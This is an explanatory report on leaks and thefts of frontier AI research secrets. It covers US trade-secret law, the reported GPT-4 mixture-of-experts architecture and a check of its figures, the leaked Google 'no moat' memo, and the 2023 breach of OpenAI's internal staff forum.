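# Documented leaks and thefts of frontier AI engineering and research secrets

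## What counts as a frontier AI secret, and how the law protects it

A frontier AI secret is unpublished knowledge about how the makers of the most capable AI systems design, train, run or test them. The makers are a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and until about 2023 they published much of this kind of knowledge. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and the mix of text it was trained on.

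OpenAI stopped doing this with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, gives many exam scores but few details of how the model works. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), then adjusted it with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the company withheld further details of the architecture, including the model's size, and of the hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction and training method. One graph compares GPT-4 with smaller models on a scale of computing where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can work out ratios but not absolute amounts.

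Later models have followed the same pattern. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the documentation of OpenAI's newer models is scattered across launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents describing a model's risks and safety tests). Parameter counts, once published in papers, have become information that someone could leak.

### What there is to hide

Three ideas about how companies build models recur in the leaks. One is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of it. OpenAI credited this stage with most of GPT-4's exam performance because the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after the human-feedback stage.

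Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The results depend heavily on which tasks a company picks and how it scores them, and neither is easy to see in the finished product.

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters that process any one token, called active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total. A leaked parameter count therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is the total or the active number.

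All of this is knowledge about a model, as distinct from the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who takes a copy of the weights and has enough chips can run the model without understanding how its developers built it. The file is large, at two terabytes for a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

A research or engineering secret has nearly the opposite properties. "Send each token to four experts out of 128" is one sentence. An engineer can carry it to a new job in memory or type it into a message, and software that watches for large file transfers will not catch it. The sentence runs nothing on its own, and a rival needs staff, data and chips to make use of it. But the rival can then use it on every later model, whereas stolen weights go out of date with the model they belong to. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*,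 accordingly list security for weights and security for "algorithmic secrets" as separate research questions. (Some engineering secrets are bulky too. A code base or a set of chip designs can run to thousands of pages, and a thief has to copy it.)

The secrets fall into six categories, though a single memo can easily contain several of them.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
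| Architecture | The design and size of the network | The number of experts, and how many of them process each token |
| Training method | The procedures and settings of a training run | How a company scores attempts in reinforcement learning |
| Training data | What goes in, where it comes from, how staff filter it | The share of computer code in the pretraining text |
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, networks and the software that runs them | The software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer |
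| Product code | The programs around the model | The source code of a coding assistant |
| Plans and internal results | Strategy, release dates, unpublished tests | A model's benchmark scores before its release |

Some secrets stay valuable much longer than others. A release date loses its value once the product is out, while a training method may stay useful for years.

### How secrets get out

An insider can copy files, as Linwei Ding did at Google with material on chips and supercomputer software, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Staff who move to a competitor can reveal secrets during job interviews or after they start work. People with access speak to journalists. Outsiders break into the systems of a company or a supplier that holds its data. Sometimes a company publishes confidential information by accident.

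The remaining channel is inference from what the company has published or from how its product behaves, which requires no leak. People tried this on GPT-4 within weeks of its release. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated that the model had about 17 trillion parameters, based on the curve in OpenAI's report that relates computing to performance. The estimate assumed that the curve followed the same law as in earlier published work and that code and ordinary language behave alike. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training text, some 60 times what it had for GPT-3 and 20 times the largest dataset anyone had reported. That gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the estimate as to believe OpenAI had that much text.

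### Trade-secret law

US law has no special category for AI secrets. Where it protects them, it mostly does so as trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists three requirements for a trade secret. Roughly, the information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

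In 2016, Congress changed the federal definition of a trade secret to require that the information be secret from people who could make money from it, rather than from "the public." A technique that every large AI company already uses therefore doesn't qualify, even if no one else knows it. But a novel combination of known elements can qualify even if each element is public. This helps AI companies, because a training recipe may consist largely of published methods, and the valuable part is which ones to combine and in what proportions.

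Reasonable measures need not be extreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) says they would ordinarily include limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential, and courts also look for confidentiality agreements. In a 2013 case about Goodyear's tire-assembly machines, an appeals court thought a jury could find a fence, a security checkpoint and signed agreements from visitors and suppliers sufficient. The company did not have to withhold information about the machines from workers who needed them for their jobs.

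Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, facts that an employee has memorized can be trade secrets, but skills and talents that the employee develops on the job cannot. This line is hard to draw in AI research. A researcher can learn from the same months of work that a particular data mix failed at large scale, which is a fact, and how to spot a failing run early, which looks more like a skill. The Justice Department holds that memorizing a secret can count as taking it, but the Congressional Research Service quotes its advice to look for tangible evidence of copying, which helps against the defense that "great minds think alike."

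### Why rivals may rediscover a secret

The owner of a trade secret can object only to misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one as improper means. It expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation, so the owner has no monopoly on the idea.

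The reasons are clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw Chemical had spent more than $1 million and many years learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation, which nobody had done before. Former employees joined Bicron, a new competitor founded in August 1969, and by April 1970 Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal too. The trial court barred the defendants from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw's parent company claimed. The Supreme Court had to decide whether federal patent law left states any room to provide such protection.

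The Court held that it did, and its reasoning included a comparison of patents and trade secrets. A patent holder can stop even someone who invents the same thing independently, but must publish the invention and loses the exclusive right after a fixed term, which was then 17 years. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and faces no time limit. In exchange, the law protects the owner only against theft and broken confidences, not against independent invention or reverse engineering, which the Court described as starting from the known product and working backward. If trade secret law covered those too, companies could have a patent's benefits indefinitely without disclosing their inventions.

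For AI, this means two laboratories can arrive at the same technique without either doing wrong, and resemblance between their models is weak evidence of theft. Accidental publication is less clear-cut. In 1974 the Court listed accidental disclosure among the fair ways of learning a secret, but under the current United States Code, a person can be liable for using or disclosing a secret if they learned in time that it was a trade secret and had come by accident or mistake. Once enough of the industry has seen the material, it is no longer secret and fails the first test.

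### The civil action and the two crimes

The owner's usual remedy is a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023) explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which supplements older state laws, lets owners sue for misappropriation in federal court. xAI has brought such suits over departing engineers. A winning owner can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, plus up to twice that sum if the misappropriation was willful and malicious. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

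Courts can also order a defendant to stop. But the United States Code forbids a federal injunction under the Act that prevents a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows." An AI company that loses a researcher to a rival therefore can't use the Act to restrict the new job based only on what the researcher knows. This rule conflicts with a doctrine that the USPTO's *Trade secrets* page calls inevitable disclosure, under which a court could keep someone from working for a competitor because they would inevitably use the old employer's secrets in the new job.

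Prosecutors can charge two crimes under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of trade secrets, section 1832, requires proof that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a secret, intended it to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. The maximum prison term is 10 years. Economic espionage, section 1831, applies when the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. That benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic, and the maximum prison term is 15 years.

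A foreign company satisfies that element only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. In the Ding case, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on this point but let the theft counts stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

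Leaks to the press fit neither crime well. According to a Justice Department manual cited by the Congressional Research Service, someone who does not intend anyone to profit from a theft has not committed the section 1832 offense. An employee who tells a reporter about an upcoming model out of vanity or alarm has therefore probably not committed it, though the employer can still fire or sue them. Federal law also grants immunity, under certain conditions, for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

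### Confirmed, reported, alleged

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from people with a stake in them. Even a trial may not reveal much about the secrets, because judges can keep them confidential during a prosecution. Someone may be convicted of stealing valuable files while the public learns only roughly what the files contained.

This report classifies claims about leaks as confirmed, reported or alleged. A claim is confirmed if the company has admitted it or a court has found it true. It is reported if somebody has published it from unnamed sources or unverified documents, and alleged if one party to a dispute asserts it. A reported claim does not become confirmed just because the company stays silent.

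One case can contain claims of all three standings. A company may admit that an intruder got in, while the account of what the intruder read comes from unnamed employees. Standings can also change. In the Ding case, a jury found in January 2026 that Ding intended to benefit China's government, but since August that intent has been only an allegation. The theft is still confirmed.

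## The reported architecture of GPT-4, 2023

Within four months of GPT-4's release, a detailed description of the design OpenAI had withheld was circulating online. It covered the model's size, mixture-of-experts structure, training text, chips and cost. None of it came from OpenAI, and the people who published it did not name their sources, so this report treats all of it as reported rather than confirmed.

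### From a podcast to a paid newsletter

Ten days after GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor put its size at 1 trillion parameters, according to Thompson (2023), whose website tracks language models. Another estimate, based on the curve in OpenAI's own report, was 17 trillion.

In June the programmer George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai and is known for hacking the iPhone, gave a more specific account on the podcast Latent Space. After one of the hosts suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that GPT-4 had "220 billion in each head" and was "an eight-way mixture model," which makes 1.76 trillion. He said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and that the system did 16 "inferences." He gave no source, and said he had rough numbers on the weights and knew less about the training.

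Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the widely used neural network toolkit PyTorch, responded on Twitter on June 20. Chintala "might have heard the same," and guessed that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud," as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). This suggests that the information spread through gossip among engineers. Chintala's tweet is not necessarily independent confirmation, since both people may have heard the rumor from the same place.

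On July 10, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, published a much longer account. It had published a leaked Google memo two months earlier. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources." In the free opening, they put GPT-4 above 1 trillion parameters and called it sparse, a term that covers mixture-of-experts designs. They kept the detailed figures for paying subscribers. In January, before GPT-4's release, Patel (2023) had promised subscribers, in *The AI Brick Wall*, some of the specific techniques that OpenAI would use in the model.

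The details stayed behind the paywall for about a day. By July 11 they were on Twitter and on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. Yam Peleg opened one summary, a Twitter thread, by announcing that GPT-4's details had leaked and "It is over." The thread later disappeared from Twitter, but Thompson kept a copy.

Most people who quote the leak are quoting a summary of a paid report based on unnamed sources. Peleg also mixed the reported figures with personal opinion, and the numbers changed as others repeated them. Thompson's one-line version lists 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each, while Peleg's thread lists 16 of about 111 billion.

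### The reported design

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. In the attention part, each token picks up information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward part then processes each token on its own. In Peleg's account, GPT-4 had 120 layers and about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-3. It had 16 versions of the feed-forward part, called experts, and each token went through two of them. All tokens used the same attention part, which had about 55 billion parameters. In the usual form of this design, every layer has its own set of experts, so "an expert of 111 billion parameters" is the sum of 120 pieces, each with a little under a billion parameters.

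Patel and Wong explained the choice by the cost of serving the model to users. To produce one token, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory. They assumed that a fast reader needs about 33 tokens per second. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would require reading 2 terabytes 33 times a second, or about 67 terabytes per second. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the newest at the time, can read about 27 terabytes per second. Patel and Wong put the practical limit for such a server at around 300 billion feed-forward parameters. A mixture of experts can have far more parameters in total and still keep its active parameters under that limit.

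Peleg wrote that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats. OpenAI reportedly used ordinary text twice and code four times. It then added millions of rows of example instructions and answers, some from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI pretrained the model on passages of up to about 8,000 tokens, then trained it further to make the version that accepts 32,000. A separate component for reading images required about 2 trillion more tokens. Peleg said only that OpenAI "might be using" speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

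Training used about 25,000 A100s, the NVIDIA chip generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 3.7 terabytes, and an A100 has only 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so OpenAI had to split the model across many chips. According to Peleg, it combined two methods. In tensor parallelism, eight chips share the work of each layer and exchange partial results, which requires the fast links inside a single server. In pipeline parallelism, each server holds a different group of layers and passes its results to the next. Training reportedly used 15 such stages, with eight layers per stage. One copy of the model therefore needed 8 × 15 = 120 chips, so 25,000 chips could train about 200 copies at once, each on different text.

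According to the thread, GPT-4 runs on clusters of 128 chips, arranged in 16 stages, when serving users. Each chip would then hold about 29 gigabytes of the model, which fits in the smaller A100. Peleg noticed that the model's 120 layers don't divide evenly by 16, and guessed that the first server holds fewer layers because it also turns tokens into the numbers the model works on.

### Checking the arithmetic

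The parameter counts can be added up directly:

- Total: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1,831 billion
- Active for each token: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion

Both figures match the thread's, about 1.8 trillion and about 280 billion parameters. Hotz's version has half as many experts, each twice as large, and comes to nearly the same total. Grouping the 16 experts in pairs gives eight of 222 billion parameters each. Hotz may have heard a garbled account of the same design, in which the 16 experts became "16 inferences." The Decoder treated the SemiAnalysis figures as confirming what Hotz and others had said, but if all of these accounts come from one source, their agreement doesn't confirm any of them.

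The amount of computing takes one more step. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also has to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much again, for a total of six operations. This gives:

- 6 × 277 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The thread has 2.15 × 10²⁵. The other way to get at the figure is through the chips. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training:

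- 25,000 chips × 312 trillion × 86,400 seconds × 90 to 100 days ≈ 6.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations

No cluster reaches its maximum, and the share it does reach is called its utilization. Here, utilization is 2.15 divided by 6.1 to 6.7, or 32% to 35%. Peleg gave 32% to 36%.

The match is mostly circular, so it provides little confirmation. The natural way to calculate utilization is to divide the computing a model needed by what the chips could have done. If Patel and Wong did that, the match confirms their arithmetic but not the figures they started from.

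The result is still mildly informative, because made-up numbers could easily have given a utilization of 5% or 150%. In January, Patel had estimated the upper limit for A100s at about 60%, and Google had reached 46.2% when training PaLM on its own chips. A figure in the thirties is low but believable for a very large run. Peleg attributed the low utilization partly to an "absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart training from a saved copy.

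The reported batch sizes are also consistent with each other. Batch size is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters, and Peleg gave it as 60 million tokens in all and 7.5 million per expert. Two of the 16 experts process each token, so the average expert should process an eighth of the batch, or 7.5 million tokens.

The thread's cost estimate of $63 million is slightly off. At $1 per chip-hour, 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days would cost $54 million to $60 million, though rounding could explain the difference. The assumed price matters more. Patel's survey in January had found a typical rate of about $1.50, which would bring the cost to $81 million to $90 million. These figures all cover a single training run, without salaries or earlier experiments.

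### Slips and oddities in the thread

Peleg wrote that producing one token takes "~560 TFLOPs," or 560 trillion operations. This is a thousand times too high, since two operations for each of 280 billion active parameters is 560 billion. His comparison figure for a model that uses all its parameters, 3,700 trillion, has the same error. If these figures were right, training would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a thousand times the total he gives a few lines later. Somebody probably wrote "tera" for "giga," so the error is only weak evidence against the rest of the leak. It can help trace copies, because anyone who repeats "560 TFLOPs" almost certainly got it from this text.

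The thread also gives the cost of serving GPT-4 as "$0.0049 cents" per 1,000 tokens. This figure must be in dollars, which makes it about half a cent. At $1 per chip-hour, a cost of 0.0049 cents would require a cluster of 128 A100s to run at about ten times its maximum speed, while a cost of $0.0049 requires about 10% of the maximum. OpenAI was charging up to 6 cents per 1,000 tokens.

The reported 55 billion attention parameters are also hard to reconcile with Peleg's claim that OpenAI used multi-query attention. In a standard Transformer, the feed-forward part of a layer has twice as many parameters as the attention part, and 111 billion to 55 billion is almost exactly that ratio. But multi-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values across attention heads, which cuts the attention parameters nearly in half. With otherwise standard proportions, GPT-4 would have had about 28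 billion of them. OpenAI could have chosen unusual proportions, or whoever supplied the 55 billion figure may have calculated it from the standard ratio.

The weakest claims are those about training data. Peleg wrote that two collections of web text, CommonCrawl and RefinedWeb, "are both 5T," meaning 5 trillion tokens, and The Decoder took this to mean that OpenAI had trained on them. RefinedWeb's creators, at a research institute in Abu Dhabi, first described it in June 2023, ten months after August 2022, when Thompson says GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have used RefinedWeb itself, though Peleg may only have meant to show how much web text exists. Peleg's subsequent suggestions are explicit guesses. They include collections of pirated books and papers, and a set of college textbooks, which Peleg labeled "my own opinion."

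Peleg also argued that OpenAI was short of good text, since it should have used twice as many tokens according to the Chinchilla results. These are Google DeepMind's findings on how much data a model of a given size should get, usually summarized as 20 tokens per parameter. That rule gives 5.5 trillion tokens for 277 billion active parameters and 37 trillion for 1.8 trillion total parameters. The reported 13 trillion tokens is more than twice the first figure and about a third of the second, so the rule by itself can't show a shortage.

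The core numbers are consistent with one another, so they are unlikely to be careless inventions, but they could still be wrong. An outside expert knew the size of GPT-3, the price and speed of GPT-4, and the specifications of NVIDIA's chips. Patel and Wong themselves reasoned from such facts to a ceiling of roughly 300 billion active parameters, and the reported figure is just below it. OpenAI's engineers may have designed the model around this limit, or someone may have used it to estimate the figure. The details that an outsider could not have worked out, such as the 120 layers or the four passes over the code, can't be checked with the same arithmetic. Researchers later found ways to infer parts of some models' designs from their behavior, but that is a separate body of work.

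### NVIDIA's "GPT-MoE-1.8T"

The best outside support came eight months later from NVIDIA, which sold OpenAI its chips. On March 18, 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang introduced the Blackwell generation of chips at the company's annual conference. *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) recorded his main example, in which training a model labeled GPT-MoE-1.8T would take 90 days on either 8,000 H100-generation chips or 2,000 Blackwell chips. "MoE" is the standard abbreviation for mixture of experts.

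The label doesn't include the number 4, but in the transcript in Rex 五四三's *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*, Huang attributes about 1.8 trillion parameters to the most advanced OpenAI model. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reported this as a statement about GPT-4. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) quoted a post about the new chips in which Jim Fan, an NVIDIA research manager, wrote "GPT-4-1.8T".

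NVIDIA kept using the example in an August 2024 presentation, where Tirumala and Wong (2024) placed GPT-MoE-1.8T on a chart next to GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, both real models with published sizes. NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* also uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE model with 16 experts" to explain how to divide a large model among 64 chips. It does not mention OpenAI or give a source for the number of experts.

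How much this adds depends on whether NVIDIA had its own information. It could have, since its engineers help large customers set up their clusters. But the figures had been public since July, and Huang said the original training had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips, a word that someone with direct knowledge would be unlikely to use. As a supplier, NVIDIA would also normally owe OpenAI confidentiality, so it could safely show a number from the internet but might have committed a breach by showing one it had learned from OpenAI.

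ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports that Huang put the computing for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵, which is near the leaked 2.15 × 10²⁵. But Huang spoke of "several trillion" training tokens. If all the parameters were active, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would correspond to about 2.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation could equally describe an ordinary model trained on much less text. NVIDIA's example supports the total size and the use of experts, but provides little evidence for the 13 trillion tokens.

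According to Windows Report, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the SemiAnalysis figures as of March 2024. The total of about 1.8 trillion parameters and the mixture-of-experts design are probably right, because Huang, Fan and Chintala, who were well placed to know, repeated them or similar numbers. The finer details come only from SemiAnalysis.

### Did OpenAI hide the design because others could copy it?

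Patel and Wong opened by claiming that OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed because "what they've built is replicable," not because of any existential risk to humanity. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Tencent, Baidu and several others to have equally capable models soon. Hotz had made the same point more crudely on the podcast, saying that companies are secretive when they're "hiding something that's not that cool" and that anyone could spend eight times the money and get the same result.

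OpenAI had given two reasons for withholding the details, competition and safety, and Patel and Wong disputed only the second. Their forecast that other companies would match GPT-4 held up well. Google, Anthropic and others did so within about a year, although Patel and Wong had not named Alibaba or DeepSeek, which later released leading open models. This shows that others could build such a model, but not why OpenAI withheld the details. A company might hide a replicable design to keep its lead, because it worries about who else will build one, or for both reasons.

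### The spread of mixture of experts

Rivals must already have known about mixture of experts before the leak. The idea was about 30 years old, and Google had published papers on two large language-processing models that used it. Its GShard paper of 2020 described a 600-billion-parameter translation model that sent each token to at most two experts, the same number as in the leaked design. Its Switch Transformer of 2021 had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and sent each token to only one expert. The techniques that Patel had promised to reveal in January had also all been presented at NeurIPS, a major research conference.

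Readers of the leak could learn that OpenAI had used this approach for its best model and that it had worked. That is useful to a company deciding how to spend tens of millions of dollars, because published methods often fail at a larger scale. The leak may have influenced the French company Mistral AI, which in December 2023, five months later, released Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with eight experts, two of them active for each token. But Mistral could have taken that design from Google's papers, and the timing fits either explanation.

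Later models moved away from the leaked recipe. Peleg's thread mentions research in which 64 to 128 experts worked better than 16, and explains that OpenAI chose 16 as the more conservative option. Other developers went the way the research pointed, with many small experts and a much smaller active share:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, as reported (2023) | 1,831 billion | 277 billion | 15% |
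| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2,400 billion | 95 billion | 4% |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5% |

NVIDIA wrote that training of frontier models "has converged on mixture of experts," the general approach in the leak, and noted in another post that DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and Qwen3 all use it. The published research is enough to explain this convergence, though the leak may have hastened it by some months. If other developers had copied the leaked design itself, one would expect more models with a few very large experts.

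By 2025 and 2026, GPT-4 mattered mainly as a unit of measurement. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts GPT-4's training at "likely around 2e25 FLOP" (2 × 10²⁵ operations). This is close to the leaked figure and may partly derive from it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates the computing for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores and adds that this amount is known to be similar to GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used Epoch's GPT-4 estimates to calculate how many such runs the largest data center could complete in a month.

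The secret of GPT-4's architecture has lost most of its value. In 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than GPT-4 reportedly had, and NVIDIA published instructions for running it. Meta's Muse Spark Open had followed by October, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*. Anyone can now look up the kind of numbers for these models that SemiAnalysis sold to subscribers for GPT-4 in 2023.

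## Leaked memos and the breach of OpenAI's staff forum

SemiAnalysis published a confidential Google document two months before it sold GPT-4's reported design to subscribers. The document was an engineer's opinion of who would win the AI race and contained almost no secret methods. The memos that have since leaked from OpenAI and Meta are mostly similar, describing a company's plans and fears and only occasionally how it builds its models. In early 2023, an intruder read technical discussions among OpenAI's staff, which were probably closer to research secrets. The public did not learn of the breach until July 2024.

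### The Google memo

Love, Metz and Alba (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *'We have no secret sauce'* that Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, posted the document on an internal Google system in early April 2023. Colleagues shared it thousands of times. An anonymous person then put it on a public Discord server and gave SemiAnalysis permission to republish it, according to Patel and Ahmad (2023) in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. (A moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors away.) Patel and Ahmad published it on May 4 and wrote that they had verified its authenticity but disagreed with it.

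According to a transcript on Podchaser, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, confirmed to the host of the podcast Decoder that the memo is genuine. He attributed it to Google's debate culture and disagreed with it. Sernau's authorship has been reported but not confirmed, since Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg and Google did not comment on the content. If Bloomberg's date is right, the leaked text is a later version than the one Sernau first posted, because its timeline of events runs to April 15.

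Sernau argued that hobbyists and universities were overtaking both Google and OpenAI because they could improve a model in days for a few hundred dollars. The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights had made this possible. Meta had launched LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week the weights were circulating publicly, so anyone could experiment on a capable model that Meta had already paid to pretrain.

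The memo's main technical point concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, or tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that The Next Platform credits to Microsoft, leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it. The correction must be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

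- Adjusted matrix = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they have only 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer. The person doing the training chooses the rank, which is 8 here. A lower rank means fewer numbers to train but allows only simpler corrections. Sernau put the reduction at "up to several thousand" times, which requires a very low rank or very large matrices. In this example, even a rank of 1 would reduce the count by a factor of 2,048.

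LoRA let one person fine-tune a model on a gaming graphics card. Its corrections to the model's weights can also be added together. One volunteer can contribute a correction for following instructions and another can contribute one for dialogue, and the sum can have a higher rank than either. Sernau concluded that a model could keep improving without anyone paying for a full training run, whereas Google discarded such improvements each time it trained a giant model from scratch.

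Sernau cited six weeks of rapid work on LLaMA as evidence. By March 12 a programmer had it running, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer. On March 30 a group of universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's chatbot Bard. In April, Berkeley researchers tested Koala, which cost $100, against ChatGPT. More than half the time, users either preferred Koala or had no preference.

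These comparisons are weaker than they look. The Koala figure counts ties, so ChatGPT may still have won more often than it lost. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers, a method Sernau called suspect. The prices leave out what Meta spent on pretraining LLaMA. Vicuna was also trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It therefore owed some of its quality to the kind of expensive model that Sernau thought was losing its advantage.

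All of these methods were public. The confidential part was Sernau's assessment that Google was neglecting LoRA and making little use of two common sources of training data: the best answers of existing models and material from other projects. Knowing what Google was not doing would be mildly useful to a rival. Sernau thought there was little left to protect anyway, because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and "we can assume they know everything we know."

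### What became of the forecast

Sernau predicted that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI unless it changed its stance, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. The first prediction has no date, so nobody can strictly refute it, but so far the market has gone the other way. OpenAI grew from almost no revenue in 2022 to a projected $13 billion in 2025 (Palazzolo, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google*). By April 2026, a funding round had valued the company at $852 billion (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*).

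Sernau's advice to stop relying on giant models also looks worse in hindsight. Google recovered its position in November 2025 with Gemini 3, whose strength came from better pretraining, according to the technology news site The Information. Leading open models also became huge. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has more than four times as many parameters as the 540-billion-parameter model that Sernau cited as cumbersome, although only a small share of Qwen's parameters are active.

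Sernau had called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its architecture for free. Three years later, Meta released its new model Muse Spark without the weights. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods. An open version followed later that year.

Sernau was more accurate about how fast knowledge would spread. Open models caught up with the 2023 version of GPT-4, but by then the closed developers had better models. Google and Anthropic narrowed OpenAI's lead the most, and they also keep their best models closed.

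### The breach of OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI technologies from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, in an article that also appeared as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. (A separate incident in 2026 did involve access to OpenAI's code.)

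OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency. The Times article appeared about 15 months after the staff meeting.

OpenAI then acknowledged the incident. A spokesperson said the company had told its board and employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue," as quoted in Jackson (2024), *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the company also says the intruder got no source code or customer data. OpenAI has therefore confirmed the breach, but the claim that the intruder took design details has only been reported. The Times disclosed in its article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI did not dispute the paper's account in its statement.

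The Times did not say which models or methods the posts concerned. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its staff were very likely discussing it at the time. Employees and suppliers also knew the details that SemiAnalysis published about GPT-4 that July, so these discussions do not make the intruder a likely source.

Some retellings contain errors. Jackson refers to several hackers, while the Times reported only one. VCPost's *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns* (2024) gives April 2023, the month of the staff meeting, as the date of the hack.

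### OpenAI's reasons for silence

According to the Times's sources, the executives kept quiet because the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The point about customers is consistent with US disclosure rules. State breach-notification laws cover people's personal data and do not require a company to announce the loss of its own research. OpenAI was also not publicly traded, so it did not owe stock-market investors an announcement.

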